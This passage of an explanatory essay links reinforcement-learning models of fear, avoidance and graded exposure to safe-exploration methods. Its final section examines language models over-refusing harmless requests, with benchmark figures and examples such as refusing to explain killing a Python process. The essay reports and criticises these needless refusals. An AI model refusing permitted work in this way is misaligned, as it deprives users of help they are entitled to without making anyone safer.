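| Plus fear with a fixed weight | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| Plus fear with a flexible weight | 7,864 | 12,206 |

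The flexible model had the best score in both comparisons. The constant tendency, which for most people was to approach, made the largest difference to the score. Adding fear with a fixed weight made very little further difference, and making the weight flexible made more.

However, the flexible model could have outperformed the fixed one for a reason unrelated to fear. Its formula multiplies the learned values by 1 − ω, so when ω falls from 0.5 to 0.2, their weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The model therefore predicts that people's choices will become more consistent with what they have learned over time, which practice alone could produce. A fairer comparison would use a model with fixed fear and choices that become more consistent during the task.

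The order of the experiment causes a similar problem because the outcomes always became more controllable in the second half. Anything else that changed with time, such as getting used to the shocks, could look like a response to lower uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues note that a stricter test would also include colours that become less predictable. Given this problem and the null results on the simple measures, the experiment is weak evidence that people reduce their fear as surprise falls.

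If they do, some anxiety disorders may come from a failure to turn fear down when a situation becomes predictable, rather than from too much fear in general. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that treatment could then help patients distinguish what they can control from what they cannot, but they have not tested this with patients.

### When surprise falls for the wrong reason

Keeping a memory of danger while reducing its control over action is useful if the danger may return. Suppose ω has fallen to 0.1 and the agent in the earlier example goes forward 79% of the time. If new harm pushes ω back up to 0.5, the chance drops to 18% at once, and the agent doesn't have to relearn which places are painful. Fear memories in animals also often survive extinction, and a new shock can revive the fear. However, any large surprise, even a pleasant one, also raises ω and makes the agent less likely to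 go forward.

In this model, each visit without pain weakens the memory by lowering Vₚ. With a learning rate of 0.1, about seven such visits halve Vₚ if the states that follow are also free of pain. Vₚ doesn't change in states the agent never visits, so only ω can reduce the influence of fear there.

But ω can fall without any evidence that the feared place is safe. If an agent stays in a familiar corner where nothing unexpected happens, Ω shrinks by 6% per step with the published settings, and ω drops from 1 to 0.1 after about 37 steps. The dogs in the shuttle box also grew calm without finding out whether the shock was still connected.

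The drop in fear is useful if the danger has gone, because the agent ventures out and discovers this. If the danger remains, the agent returns with little protection and has to be hurt again before ω rises. This resembles the cycle that Lipton and colleagues set out to prevent, except that here the agent still remembers the danger but has stopped acting on that memory.

A single average for all states can make an agent too bold. Using a separate average for each state would prevent this, but an avoided state would keep the high average from the agent's last visit. Fear would then retain its full influence there, and the agent might never return, leaving it in a learning trap.

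In both cases, the rule reduces fear according to how well the agent predicts its experience, even though fear should depend on how thoroughly the agent has tested what it fears. Fear of a state could instead weaken with the number of uneventful visits to it, n, for example by setting ω to 1/(1 + n). Nine such visits would reduce the weight from 1 to 0.1, while time spent elsewhere would not change it. Random outcomes would sustain the fear only if they were harmful. This rule still gives a frightened agent no reason to make the first visit, so something else would have to bring it to the state it avoids.

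## An avoidant agent treated by graded exposure

One way to bring an agent back to a place it avoids is to penalize the avoidance, much as a therapist might ask a patient to do without their usual precautions. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) tried this with agents that had learned to avoid a rewarding route. After the punishment for using that route stopped, about one agent in five took it. When Prasad instead penalized the alternative for a while, about nine in ten did.

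The study trains agents to show seven patterns of behaviour, which Prasad names after psychiatric conditions. Two of them, anxiety and PTSD (post-traumatic stress disorder), involve avoidance. Prasad cautions that the labels are computational analogies that nobody has checked against the behaviour of people or animals.

### Two ways to make an agent avoid

The agent moves around a small grid by turning left, turning right or stepping forward, and sees only part of the grid at a time. It learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that keeps each change to the policy small. The critic also receives six numbers called appraisals, which summarize things like the distance to the goal and how well the agent predicted its last reward. Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed introduced this design in *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), but they ran each version once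 and decided afterwards which disorder its behaviour resembled. In the new study, Prasad chose the measures in advance and trained at least ten agents per dose, each from a different random starting point.

In the anxiety condition, the agent chooses between two goals that are equally far away. One is behind a corridor lined with lava. The other is in the open but is worth only 15% as much. The lava is a real danger. In MiniGrid, the software on which these grids are based, stepping on lava ends the episode with no reward, as *NovGrid* (2022) explains. But an agent that keeps to the path can walk past it unharmed. Prasad discouraged the walk by subtracting a penalty at every step:

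penalty = w × (threats in view / all threats)

For example, suppose the better goal is worth 1 and the agent takes six steps with half of the lava in view. With w = 0.3, the penalty for the walk is 6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.9, more than the 0.85 difference between the two goals. With w = 0.01, the penalty is 0.03, and the corridor is still a much better choice.

In the PTSD condition, a tile on the short route to the goal shocks the agent, which can avoid the tile by taking a long detour. The table shows how agents behaved as the doses rose.

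| Dose | Penalty (w) | Chose the better goal | Shock | Average distance from the shock tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% | 0 | 2.2 |
| Lowest | 0.01 | 43% | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Second | 0.03 | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Highest | 0.3 | 0% | 0.4 | 5.8 |

Agents with the highest penalty never chose the better goal but still reached the other one, so they could still do the task. Prasad excluded agents that failed more than half of their episodes, because an agent that makes no progress also stays away from lava.

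Using 73% as the baseline overstates the effect of the penalty, because that figure comes from agents without appraisals. Agents with appraisals and no penalty chose the better goal only 53% of the time, and the drop from 53% to 43% could be due to chance. Although agents without appraisals always completed the task, even unpunished agents often settled for the poor goal. They may have found the easy goal first and stopped exploring, which would be a learning trap that needs no punishment.

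Prasad also checked whether any penalty of the same size would cause avoidance. In three control versions, the penalty was random, followed a different appraisal, or came at shuffled times unrelated to the lava. Agents in these versions took the risky route 80% to 100% of the time, so the avoidance depends on the link between the penalty and the lava.

In the PTSD condition, the detour that Prasad describes as overgeneralized avoidance takes the agent around a tile that does give a shock. If the shock is large enough, the detour is the better route. In the anxiety condition too, the safe goal can be the best choice while the penalty lasts. The avoidance becomes excessive only when the punishment ends, as it did for the dogs in the shuttle box. The experiment is therefore about how avoidance persists, not whether it spreads to harmless lookalikes.

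### When the punishment stops

Prasad took agents trained at the highest dose and trained them further, either with the punishment removed or with everything unchanged. Prasad did the same with agents from three other conditions, labelled mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction. In the mania condition, agents lost reward whenever threats were out of view, so they stayed close to lava and often died in it. In the obsessive-compulsive condition, agents earned a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, and in the addiction condition they earned a bonus on a particular tile. Each cell in the table shows the average result for five agents.

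| Condition | Measure | Penalty or bonus kept | Penalty or bonus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Chose the better goal | 0% | 20% |
| PTSD | Took the short route | 0% | 20% |
| Mania | Died | 53% | 0% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Checking rate | 23% | 0% |
| Addiction | Time on the bonus tile | 68% | 0% |

The last three conditions disappeared at once, while most of the avoidance remained. This is the asymmetry behind the hot stove effect. An agent drawn to a tile by a bonus keeps going there, so it soon finds that the bonus is gone. An avoidant agent keeps taking the safe route, which still works, so it doesn't find out that the other route has improved.

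Whether an agent adapts to a change seems to depend on whether its current behaviour brings it into contact with that change, rather than on punishment itself. In another condition, labelled impulsivity, Prasad lowered the discount factor so that agents preferred a small reward nearby to a larger one further away. Restoring the discount factor didn't change their choice, because they never went far enough to collect the larger reward.

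The quick recovery from checking also shows that the labels fit only loosely. These agents checked to earn a bonus and stopped when the bonus ended. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often check to prevent harm, and therapists treat such checking with response prevention, which Prasad needed only for the avoidant agents.

The 20% figure probably averages over agents that behaved differently. If one agent always took the feared route and the other four never did, the margin of error would be exactly the published 39 percentage points. In the anxiety condition, those four would have given up 85% of the reward they could have earned in every episode.

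Prasad's agents kept avoiding the corridor despite this large loss, whereas rats in the experiments by López-Moraga and colleagues left the safe platform when staying there meant losing food. The rats had learned to press the lever for food before they ever heard the tone. The agents had trained with the penalty from the start, so they may never have learned how much the corridor was worth. Losing a reward can't affect an agent's choices if the agent has no estimate of that reward. Many patients, however, remember what they did before they became afraid.

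Prasad also trained agents that would have allowed a closer comparison. These agents first learned the task without a penalty. Prasad then added a penalty, and they became almost fully avoidant within 150,000 steps, a quarter of the usual training. Treating them could show whether an earlier memory of the better goal makes recovery easier.

### Why some agents find out by themselves

In the model by Moutoussis and colleagues, avoidance faded without treatment because each slightly later jump still ended in a safe escape. The corridor has no such gradual reward, because the better goal comes only at the end. An avoidant agent that must make six moves in a row, and makes each with a probability of 10%, will get through by accident about once in a million attempts.

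The layout and the learning method can make accidental discovery more likely. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2025) trained agents in a maze where lava blocked a shortcut, then made the lava harmless without any signal. An ordinary PPO agent learned to use the shortcut after about 139,000 steps. Balloch attributes this to small random variations in behaviour that occasionally took the agent onto the lava.

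Another agent, DreamerV2, never found the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. It learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences simulated by that model. The model continued to predict that lava was deadly, so the agent kept learning to avoid it. These results, which first appeared in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), are averages of only three runs. In a separate comparison of eleven exploration methods, Balloch found that some never discovered that the lava had become harmless either. When an old danger disappears, the familiar route works as well as before, so the agent's reward doesn't drop and force it to change its behaviour, as it would if a new danger appeared.

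Prasad's result with removal therefore shows only that avoidance can persist in a standard agent. With more random exploration or a shorter corridor, more than one agent in five might have recovered.

### Making the safe route costly

Prasad first tried to treat the avoidant agents by rewarding them for reaching the feared route. This failed because they never went there to collect the reward. Prasad then successfully treated them by penalizing the safe route and reducing the penalty to zero during training. Because the agents already take the safe route, the penalty starts to change their behaviour immediately.

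Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each trip to the safe goal. (Prasad used a coefficient of 0.5 but doesn't specify whether it applied to each step or each trip.) The safe goal is then worth 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35, and the agent starts trying other actions. Some of these attempts take it down the corridor to a reward of 1. Once the penalty fades, the safe goal is worth 0.15 again, still much less than 1, so the agent has no reason to return to it.

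After the treatment, Prasad tested the agents in the original environment, without the penalty on the safe route. Agents in the anxiety condition chose the better goal 93% of the time, and those in the PTSD condition took the short route 90% of the time. The margins of error again fit an all-or-nothing pattern, in which 14 of 15 agents recovered in the anxiety condition and 9 of 10 in the PTSD condition. If that pattern is right, and if removal and exposure worked equally well, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 experiments for anxiety and one in 60 for PTSD. The advantage of exposure is therefore probably real, even though only five agents per condition went through simple removal.

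Prasad calls the treatment a graded exposure curriculum with response prevention. Unlike most patients, Prasad's agents faced the whole corridor from the start. The pressure to enter it was graded instead, starting at its strongest and gradually decreasing. The closest human parallel is Pittig's experiment, in which people used a safety behaviour less when using it meant missing rewards.

A curriculum closer to the clinical method might begin with a short corridor and lengthen it as the agent learns. This curriculum might also make the simple reward effective, because the agent could reach the end of a very short corridor by accident.

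### How much the recovery shows

The treated agents took the better goal more often than agents that had never been punished, which did so 53% or 73% of the time depending on whether they had appraisals. This is an improvement on the task, but it suggests the treatment did more than undo the effects of the penalty. The treatment might push any agent that has settled for the poor goal towards the better one, whether or not punishment was the cause.

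A penalty unrelated to lava might have a similar effect. In the control versions described above, agents with such a penalty chose the risky route at least 80% of the time, more often than unpunished agents with appraisals. Prasad could check this by giving some avoidant agents a random penalty that fades on the same schedule. If they recovered too, the treatment would work by disrupting a settled policy rather than by making avoidance in particular less attractive.

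The recovery lasted after the penalty had faded, but Prasad didn't test for a return of fear as researchers do with animals. Giving the agent one more shock would have been comparable to a reinstatement test, and moving the corridor to a new grid would have been comparable to a renewal test. Prasad considers the results compatible with the inhibitory learning account of exposure, in which the old fear memory survives beside a new one. However, the agent doesn't store the two memories separately, and further training may have overwritten the old policy. Its stable recovery is therefore weak evidence about relapse in patients.

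All of these agents acted in small, simple grids. Prasad also tested three of the seven conditions in a three-dimensional world, where a different agent learned from raw images. The effects of the conditions labelled depression and addiction appeared there too, but those of anxiety did not. Agents without any penalty already took the safe route every time, so a penalty could not make them more avoidant. Prasad attributes this to the environment's design and reports no exposure treatment there. The article also gives five agents per condition in one place and three in another.

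Those unpunished agents avoid the risky route even though approaching it has never led to a penalty. Treating them could show whether exposure also works when there is no earlier punishment to undo.

### Whether treated agents still avoid real lava

Prasad reports which route the treated agents chose, but not how often they died or how they behaved around lava elsewhere. An agent has to walk down the corridor without stepping on lava to reach the better goal, so most treated agents probably still avoided the lava there. They could have done this by memorizing one safe path, which would not protect them if the lava moved.

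How often an agent takes the feared route is a poor measure of safety. Prasad trained some other agents in the study with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and they took the risky route to the better goal every time, which would count as complete success by that measure. But when Prasad used the same method in a different grid with lava, the agents reached the goal in only 6% of episodes because exploring led them into the lava.

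The treatment also includes no check on whether the feared route is safe. If lava had blocked the corridor completely, the penalty would still have pushed the agent towards it. In the example above, the safe goal is worth −0.35 at the start, while dying in lava is worth 0 under MiniGrid's usual rule, so the agent would score higher by dying. Sanchez and colleagues saw a similar problem: agents penalized at every step died sooner than those without the penalty. Someone training an agent would therefore need to choose routes known to be safe, as therapists do with exposures.

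To test protection, an experimenter could place treated, untreated and never-punished agents in new grids with lava in different positions and compare how often each group dies. For the PTSD condition, the experimenter could include two shock tiles that look different and switch off only one. After good treatment, the agent would return to the harmless tile but still avoid the other.

A further test would make the feared route dangerous again and count how many times the agent gets hurt before it returns to the detour. Balloch ran a version of this with agents that had learned to cross harmless lava, which then became deadly. PPO needed about 2.1 million steps to settle on a safe route, about 15 times as many as it had needed to start using lava that became harmless. Part of the difference is that the safe route was longer and harder to learn. Still, an agent that has lost its caution could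 get hurt many times before regaining it.

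## Widening the region an agent treats as safe

Prasad's treatment would have pushed an agent towards the feared route even if lava had blocked it. Constrained reinforcement learning guards against this kind of mistake by setting an explicit limit on harm. At each step the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost. It looks for the policy that earns the most reward on average while satisfying

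expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. For example, a delivery robot might earn 1 for each parcel and incur a cost of 1 for each collision, with a limit of 0.1 per day. If each collision instead took 10 off the reward, the robot would accept one whenever it allowed more than ten extra deliveries. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, recommend keeping reward and cost apart for this reason. The limit applies only to the average, however, so a robot that hits someone every ten days complies with it.

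Many methods enforce the limit d with a penalty whose weight, λ, adjusts automatically. The agent maximizes reward − λ × (cost − d), and λ rises while the cost is above d and falls towards zero while it is below.

### Staying safe by not finishing the task

The agent has to estimate the cost of its options, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* why these estimates tend to be too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the other, so it averages 9.

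An overestimate of a route's cost can last longer than an underestimate because the agent avoids the route and so doesn't gather the data that would correct the error. This is called the hot stove effect. If the limit is 10 and a route with a true cost of 8 appears to cost 12, the agent keeps avoiding it even though the limit allows it.

Planning for bad luck can have the same result even when the estimates are accurate. Suppose a route costs 5 on nine trips out of ten and 25 on the tenth. Its average cost is 7, within a limit of 10, but a method that applies the limit to the worst tenth of trips would reject it.

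Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, tested two such strict methods. CPPO limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, and Sauté aims to stay within the limit every time. The agents had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, and every step towards it added to the cost. In a navigation task, the average cost was 74 with Sauté and 97 with CPPO, compared with 133 for RESPO, a less strict method. Pan and colleagues report that agents trained with the strict methods often kept the cost down by staying in safe but unproductive places and not completing the task.

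The comparison put the strict methods at a disadvantage because Pan and colleagues set the cost limit at the average cost of their own method, RAPCPO. An agent that has to stay below that average even on a bad run has very little choice in how it acts.

RAPCPO requires the agent to reach the goal safely with at least a chosen probability, p, so an agent that stays put fails. In the navigation task, the RAPCPO agent reached the goal in 78% of runs, at an average cost of 62. In a separate task, a simulated hopping robot barely moved when p was 0. With p between 0.1 and 0.7, it often reached the goal at a moderate extra cost. Raising p to 0.8 or above increased the cost sharply but improved the success rate little.

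This requirement can also make an agent too cautious. RAPCPO starts from a guaranteed minimum for the probability of success, but discounting shrinks that minimum at every step. With a discount factor of 0.999, a route that always succeeds after 700 steps has a guaranteed minimum of only 50%. Pan and colleagues therefore divided the minimum by the average discount on successful runs. The corrected figure is more realistic but no longer guaranteed, and using it led to policies with lower costs.

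### Certifying new points from tested ones

An agent could instead start somewhere safe and extend its territory a little at a time. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method for this called SafeOpt, which looks for the best of a set of options without trying any that score below a threshold. For example, the options might be patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, with a threshold meant to rule out painful patterns.

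SafeOpt needs at least one option that the designer already knows to be safe. After each trial it updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of each option from the results for similar ones and gives a range for every prediction. Let ℓ be the lower end of the range for a certain option. If scores can change by at most L per unit of distance, SafeOpt certifies as safe every other option whose distance r satisfies

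ℓ − L × r ≥ h

Suppose safety at a tested point is at least 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 and L is 2. A point 0.3 away must then have safety of at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, so SafeOpt certifies everything within 0.3. If L is 4, the radius is only 0.15.

With L at 2, the agent can now test a point at the edge, 0.3 from the start. If safety there is at least 0.7, SafeOpt certifies another 0.25 beyond it, but if safety is only 0.3, SafeOpt certifies another 0.05. The safe region therefore grows more slowly near danger.

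SafeOpt chooses its next test from the certified options that might be the best and those that would certify new options if they scored as well as they plausibly could. It tries the most uncertain of these. The lower end of each option's range determines whether the agent may try it, and the upper end whether it is worth trying. This rule gives the agent a reason to test options at the edge of the region it treats as safe, which a fear signal that merely fades does not.

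SafeOpt resembles graded exposure because each step makes the next one possible. But it cannot cross a region of unsafe options, so it may never find a better option on the other side. Sui and colleagues prove only that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds an option nearly as good as the best it can reach safely. The proof requires a safe starting point, a correct L, bounded noise and a limit on how complicated the pattern of scores can be.

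### How far evidence of safety spreads

The assumed rate L has much the same effect as the width of a generalization gradient, although this comparison is my own. The smaller L is, the wider the area that one good result certifies as safe, just as safety spreads further along a flatter gradient. SafeOpt also keeps the agent away from every point it hasn't certified, as if danger generalized to all of them. In the model that Norbury and colleagues fitted to people's choices, harm also generalized much further than safety. Unlike a gradient, which describes how a learner responds, L is an assumption about the world and can be wrong.

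If the true rate is 4 and the designer assumes 2, SafeOpt will certify a point 0.3 away whose safety value could be as low as −0.4. Assuming too high a rate is safe but wasteful, because doubling the assumed rate L halves the radius of the certified region, which leaves a quarter of the area in two dimensions and an eighth of the volume in three.

Setting the rate L too high can also stop the expansion completely. Suppose the options lie 0.2 apart and the true safety of the first is 0.8. With L at 2, its neighbour has a safety of at least 0.4, so the agent can move on. With L at 4, the neighbour's guaranteed safety is 0, so the safety guarantee creates a learning trap in which the agent stays at its starting point however often it repeats the test.

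*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* calls the extra setting in methods of this kind critical, and proposes using the Gaussian process directly instead. A Gaussian process still relies on an assumption about how similar neighbouring points are, so the designer must get the smoothness roughly right either way.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

In SafeOpt, trying one option does not affect what the agent can do next. A car's speed now, however, determines whether it can stop in time later. Wendl and colleagues handle such problems with a method called SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy learned in a simulator or from old data. While the agent tries out a new policy, SOOPER checks before each action whether

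cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < d

The second term is the expected cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy from then on, plus an allowance for uncertainty. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

For example, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already used 4 of it. The proposed action is expected to add 3, and the allowance for uncertainty is 4, which brings the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the allowance to 1, the total is 8 and the agent can go ahead. Its caution falls because it has learned about this kind of situation, whereas the fear weight in the model by Mahajan and colleagues could also fall after an uneventful period elsewhere.

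SOOPER encourages the agent to collect such data by adding a bonus for uncertainty during planning. The agent plans in a simulation learned from experience, where mistakes do no harm. Uncertainty makes a situation more attractive in planning but harder to enter in reality. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent is credited with a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. This teaches the agent to act without the cautious policy when it can safely earn more. Agents relied on the cautious policy less as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings in two tasks, costs stayed high.

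They also tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the cautious policy had been trained on. In all five, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and SOOPER earned at least about as much reward as any other method that kept to the limit. With a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres, it earned roughly twice as much as the cautious policy by the end of training, again within the limit. In another simulation, agents that started from three policies with different degrees of caution all ended up performing well, so starting out too cautious need not limit an agent permanently.

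Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the limit in every episode and approaches the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that random disturbances follow a bell curve. It also assumes that the agent's range of plausible models includes the true environment, and that the designer knows how sharply movements and costs can change, much as SafeOpt requires a known L. In the experiments, neural networks estimated the uncertainty. If they underestimate it, the allowance is too small and the guarantee no longer applies.

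### Exploring up to the cost limit

COX-Q (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*) does not need to start from a cautious policy. The agent changes its usual action in the direction that might increase reward the most, but only until the estimated cost reaches a set limit. If the limit is 10, the current estimate is 8 and a full unit of change would add 4, the agent can change its action by half a unit.

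When the estimated cost is above the limit, COX-Q searches for a change that should increase reward without increasing cost. It also allows only smaller changes if recent costs have been too high. To counter underestimation of cost, it can discard the lowest of its cost predictions.

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with ORAC, which also explores optimistically but does not limit the cost of exploring. Both learned costs in the same way. The table shows the results of 2,000 test drives in each of three simulated traffic situations, and the number of collisions and off-road events during training. A timeout means the car had not reached its goal after 60 seconds.

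| Situation and method | Test collisions | Test timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking, COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection, ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection, COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction, ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction, COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

In the overtaking task, hesitating did not make the ORAC car visibly safer. It failed to finish in time on 44% of drives, yet it collided about as often as the COX-Q car.

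These figures come from a single training run per method, so chance may have played a large part. The COX-Q car also collided on 5% of overtaking drives, far more than the limit of 0.01 allows. With a cost of 10 per collision, that limit permits about one collision in 1,000 drives. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results in this task to simulated cars that change lanes instantly and without signalling.

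In tests with walking robots, repeated ten times, COX-Q generally kept costs during training near or below the limit. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, it underestimated them early on and so exceeded the limit. COX-Q has no formal guarantee of safety. Its rule for how far to explore works only if the cost estimates are accurate, and they are least reliable at the start, when the agent has little data.

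### A memory for costly places

Gao and colleagues tackle underestimated costs with a method called MICE. It stores states where the agent has incurred a cost in what they call a flashbulb memory, after the vivid memories people form of dangerous events. The agent then pays an extra cost in states that resemble the stored ones. For a single stored state at distance r, the extra cost before rescaling is

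√(0.001 / (r² + 0.001))

The formula gives 1 at a distance of 0, 0.30 at 0.1 and 0.10 at 0.3, so it builds a generalization gradient into the agent. The penalty is larger when several stored states are nearby, though only the ten nearest count.

The extra cost could make the agent avoid too much, so MICE also adjusts the weight given to that cost. It lowers the weight when the estimated cost is higher than the cost the agent actually incurs, and raises it when the estimate is too low. The weight also includes a factor that shrinks towards zero as updates accumulate, so in the long run protection depends on the ordinary cost estimate having become accurate.

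Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Over six training runs per task, MICE broke the cost limit less than the other methods while earning similar or higher rewards. In one test, they replaced its extra cost, which varied by state, with a fixed one. Rewards fell, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3. Making the agent more cautious in particular states therefore protected it better than making it equally cautious everywhere.

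However, MICE can correct overestimates only along routes the agent currently takes, because it measures the true cost only there. If the agent avoids a harmless place because it resembles a costly one, MICE has no measurements to show that the estimate is too high. The memory also draws on unsafe states from the previous round of training, so a danger the agent has avoided for a while could drop out of it. Lipton and colleagues designed their danger store to prevent this forgetting.

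MICE has two theoretical guarantees. One bounds how far a single update can take the agent over the cost limit, provided the new policy stays close to the old one. The other shows that the cost estimates eventually become correct, but it assumes a finite number of states, a separate table entry for every action in each state, and infinitely many trials of each of those actions. An agent that keeps avoiding a place does not try the actions there often enough to meet this last condition, so the proof does not cover a false fear that persists through avoidance.

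## Language models that refuse harmless requests

A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program. Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, refused to help because it would not advise on harming any living being, including a Python process. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request that usually resembles a harmful one. It deprives the user of a useful answer without making anyone safer. Language models have also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

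XSTest, an early benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 harmless requests of this kind and 200 harmful ones with similar wording, so it tests for both needless refusals and harmful answers.

### How often models make each mistake

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both mistakes in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They collected more than 7 million responses to XSTest and three larger prompt sets, then used another language model to sort the responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The table shows four models' results on OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 harmless requests that look risky and several hundred harmful ones.

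| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the distance between the curves for harmless and harmful requests, in standard deviations. It is based on the two bell curves from Nesse's smoke detector example and assumes that a model refuses any request that looks riskier than some threshold. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B separate the two kinds of request about equally well but have very different thresholds. Qwen-2.5-7B makes few mistakes of either kind because it separates them better, while Airavata-7B makes many of both.

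Across all the models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. They concluded that refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting how a model handles harmful requests. This result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation in the published rates is about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer unsafe answers to harmful ones. With so few models, that could be chance.

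The published XSTest rates are probably too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests the calculation divided the number of refusals by all 450 requests instead of the 250 harmless ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the harmless requests rather than 4.2%, and Llama 2 refused 17.6% rather than 9.8%.

Over-refusal also affects some groups of people more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average for that set of prompts. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. By contrast, Airavata responded unsafely to 9% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training data contain many examples of hatred about race and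 religion but few about disability.

They also argue that training after the initial stage matters more than a model's architecture or size, because models from the same family behave alike. The Llama models fit this poorly, since Llama-3.3-70B refused only 0.26% of the harmless OR-Bench requests. The over-refusal rates are fairly reliable, since a second judge model gave nearly the same ones. The two judges agreed much less about which answers were unsafe.

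### The newest models and their safeguards

The models in the audit date from 2023 to early 2025. Newer commercial models refuse fewer harmless requests. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely to unsafe requests and makes fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol.

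A harmless request can fail even when the model would have answered it, because developers also use classifiers, separate programs that screen for misuse and can block requests. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at tasks useful in cyberattacks, and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. These classifiers made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards, which block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, can get in the way of harmless users.

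These blocks may be justified even when most of them are unnecessary. A more capable model increases the damage done by helping an attacker, which is L in the threshold formula from the first section, so it makes sense to block requests at a lower chance of harm. Developers can also reduce the chance of harm by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply to use Mythos.

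### Harmless requests in longer conversations

Most benchmarks test one request at a time. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested both single requests and conversations of 20 turns. Their 340 harmless single requests covered 12 types, such as figures of speech, history questions and role-play. Averaged across the types, full or partial refusals ranged from 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. (The article's text gives 57.2% as the overall rate for Qwen2-VL, but its table shows that this is the rate for role-play alone.)

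Qwen2-VL fully refused 48% of questions about historical events, such as one about the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre, but answered every request for a definition, including one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. Its refusals therefore did not depend only on how dangerous the information was. It also refused the highest share of harmful requests, 91% compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1.

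For the conversations, Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a magical civilization or an ethics course, with 20 requests each. Every request was harmless within its scenario, though many would be harmful outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of requests over the first 5 turns but 56% over all 20, or about 51% over the last 15. Qwen2-VL's compliance fell from just under 40% to 27%.

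Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that build up as each response becomes part of the context for later ones. A needless refusal early on could then lead to more. But the models received the description of the scenario only with the first request. After that, they received only the new request and up to four of their own latest responses, so by the sixth turn even the response to the first request was gone. A model that no longer had the information that made a request harmless might have been right to refuse it. Repeating the description at every turn would show how much of the decline comes from this missing information.

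### Repetitive safety data

Developers teach models to refuse partly through supervised fine-tuning. They take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on requests paired with written responses, which makes those responses more likely. For harmful requests, the response is often a standard apology and refusal.

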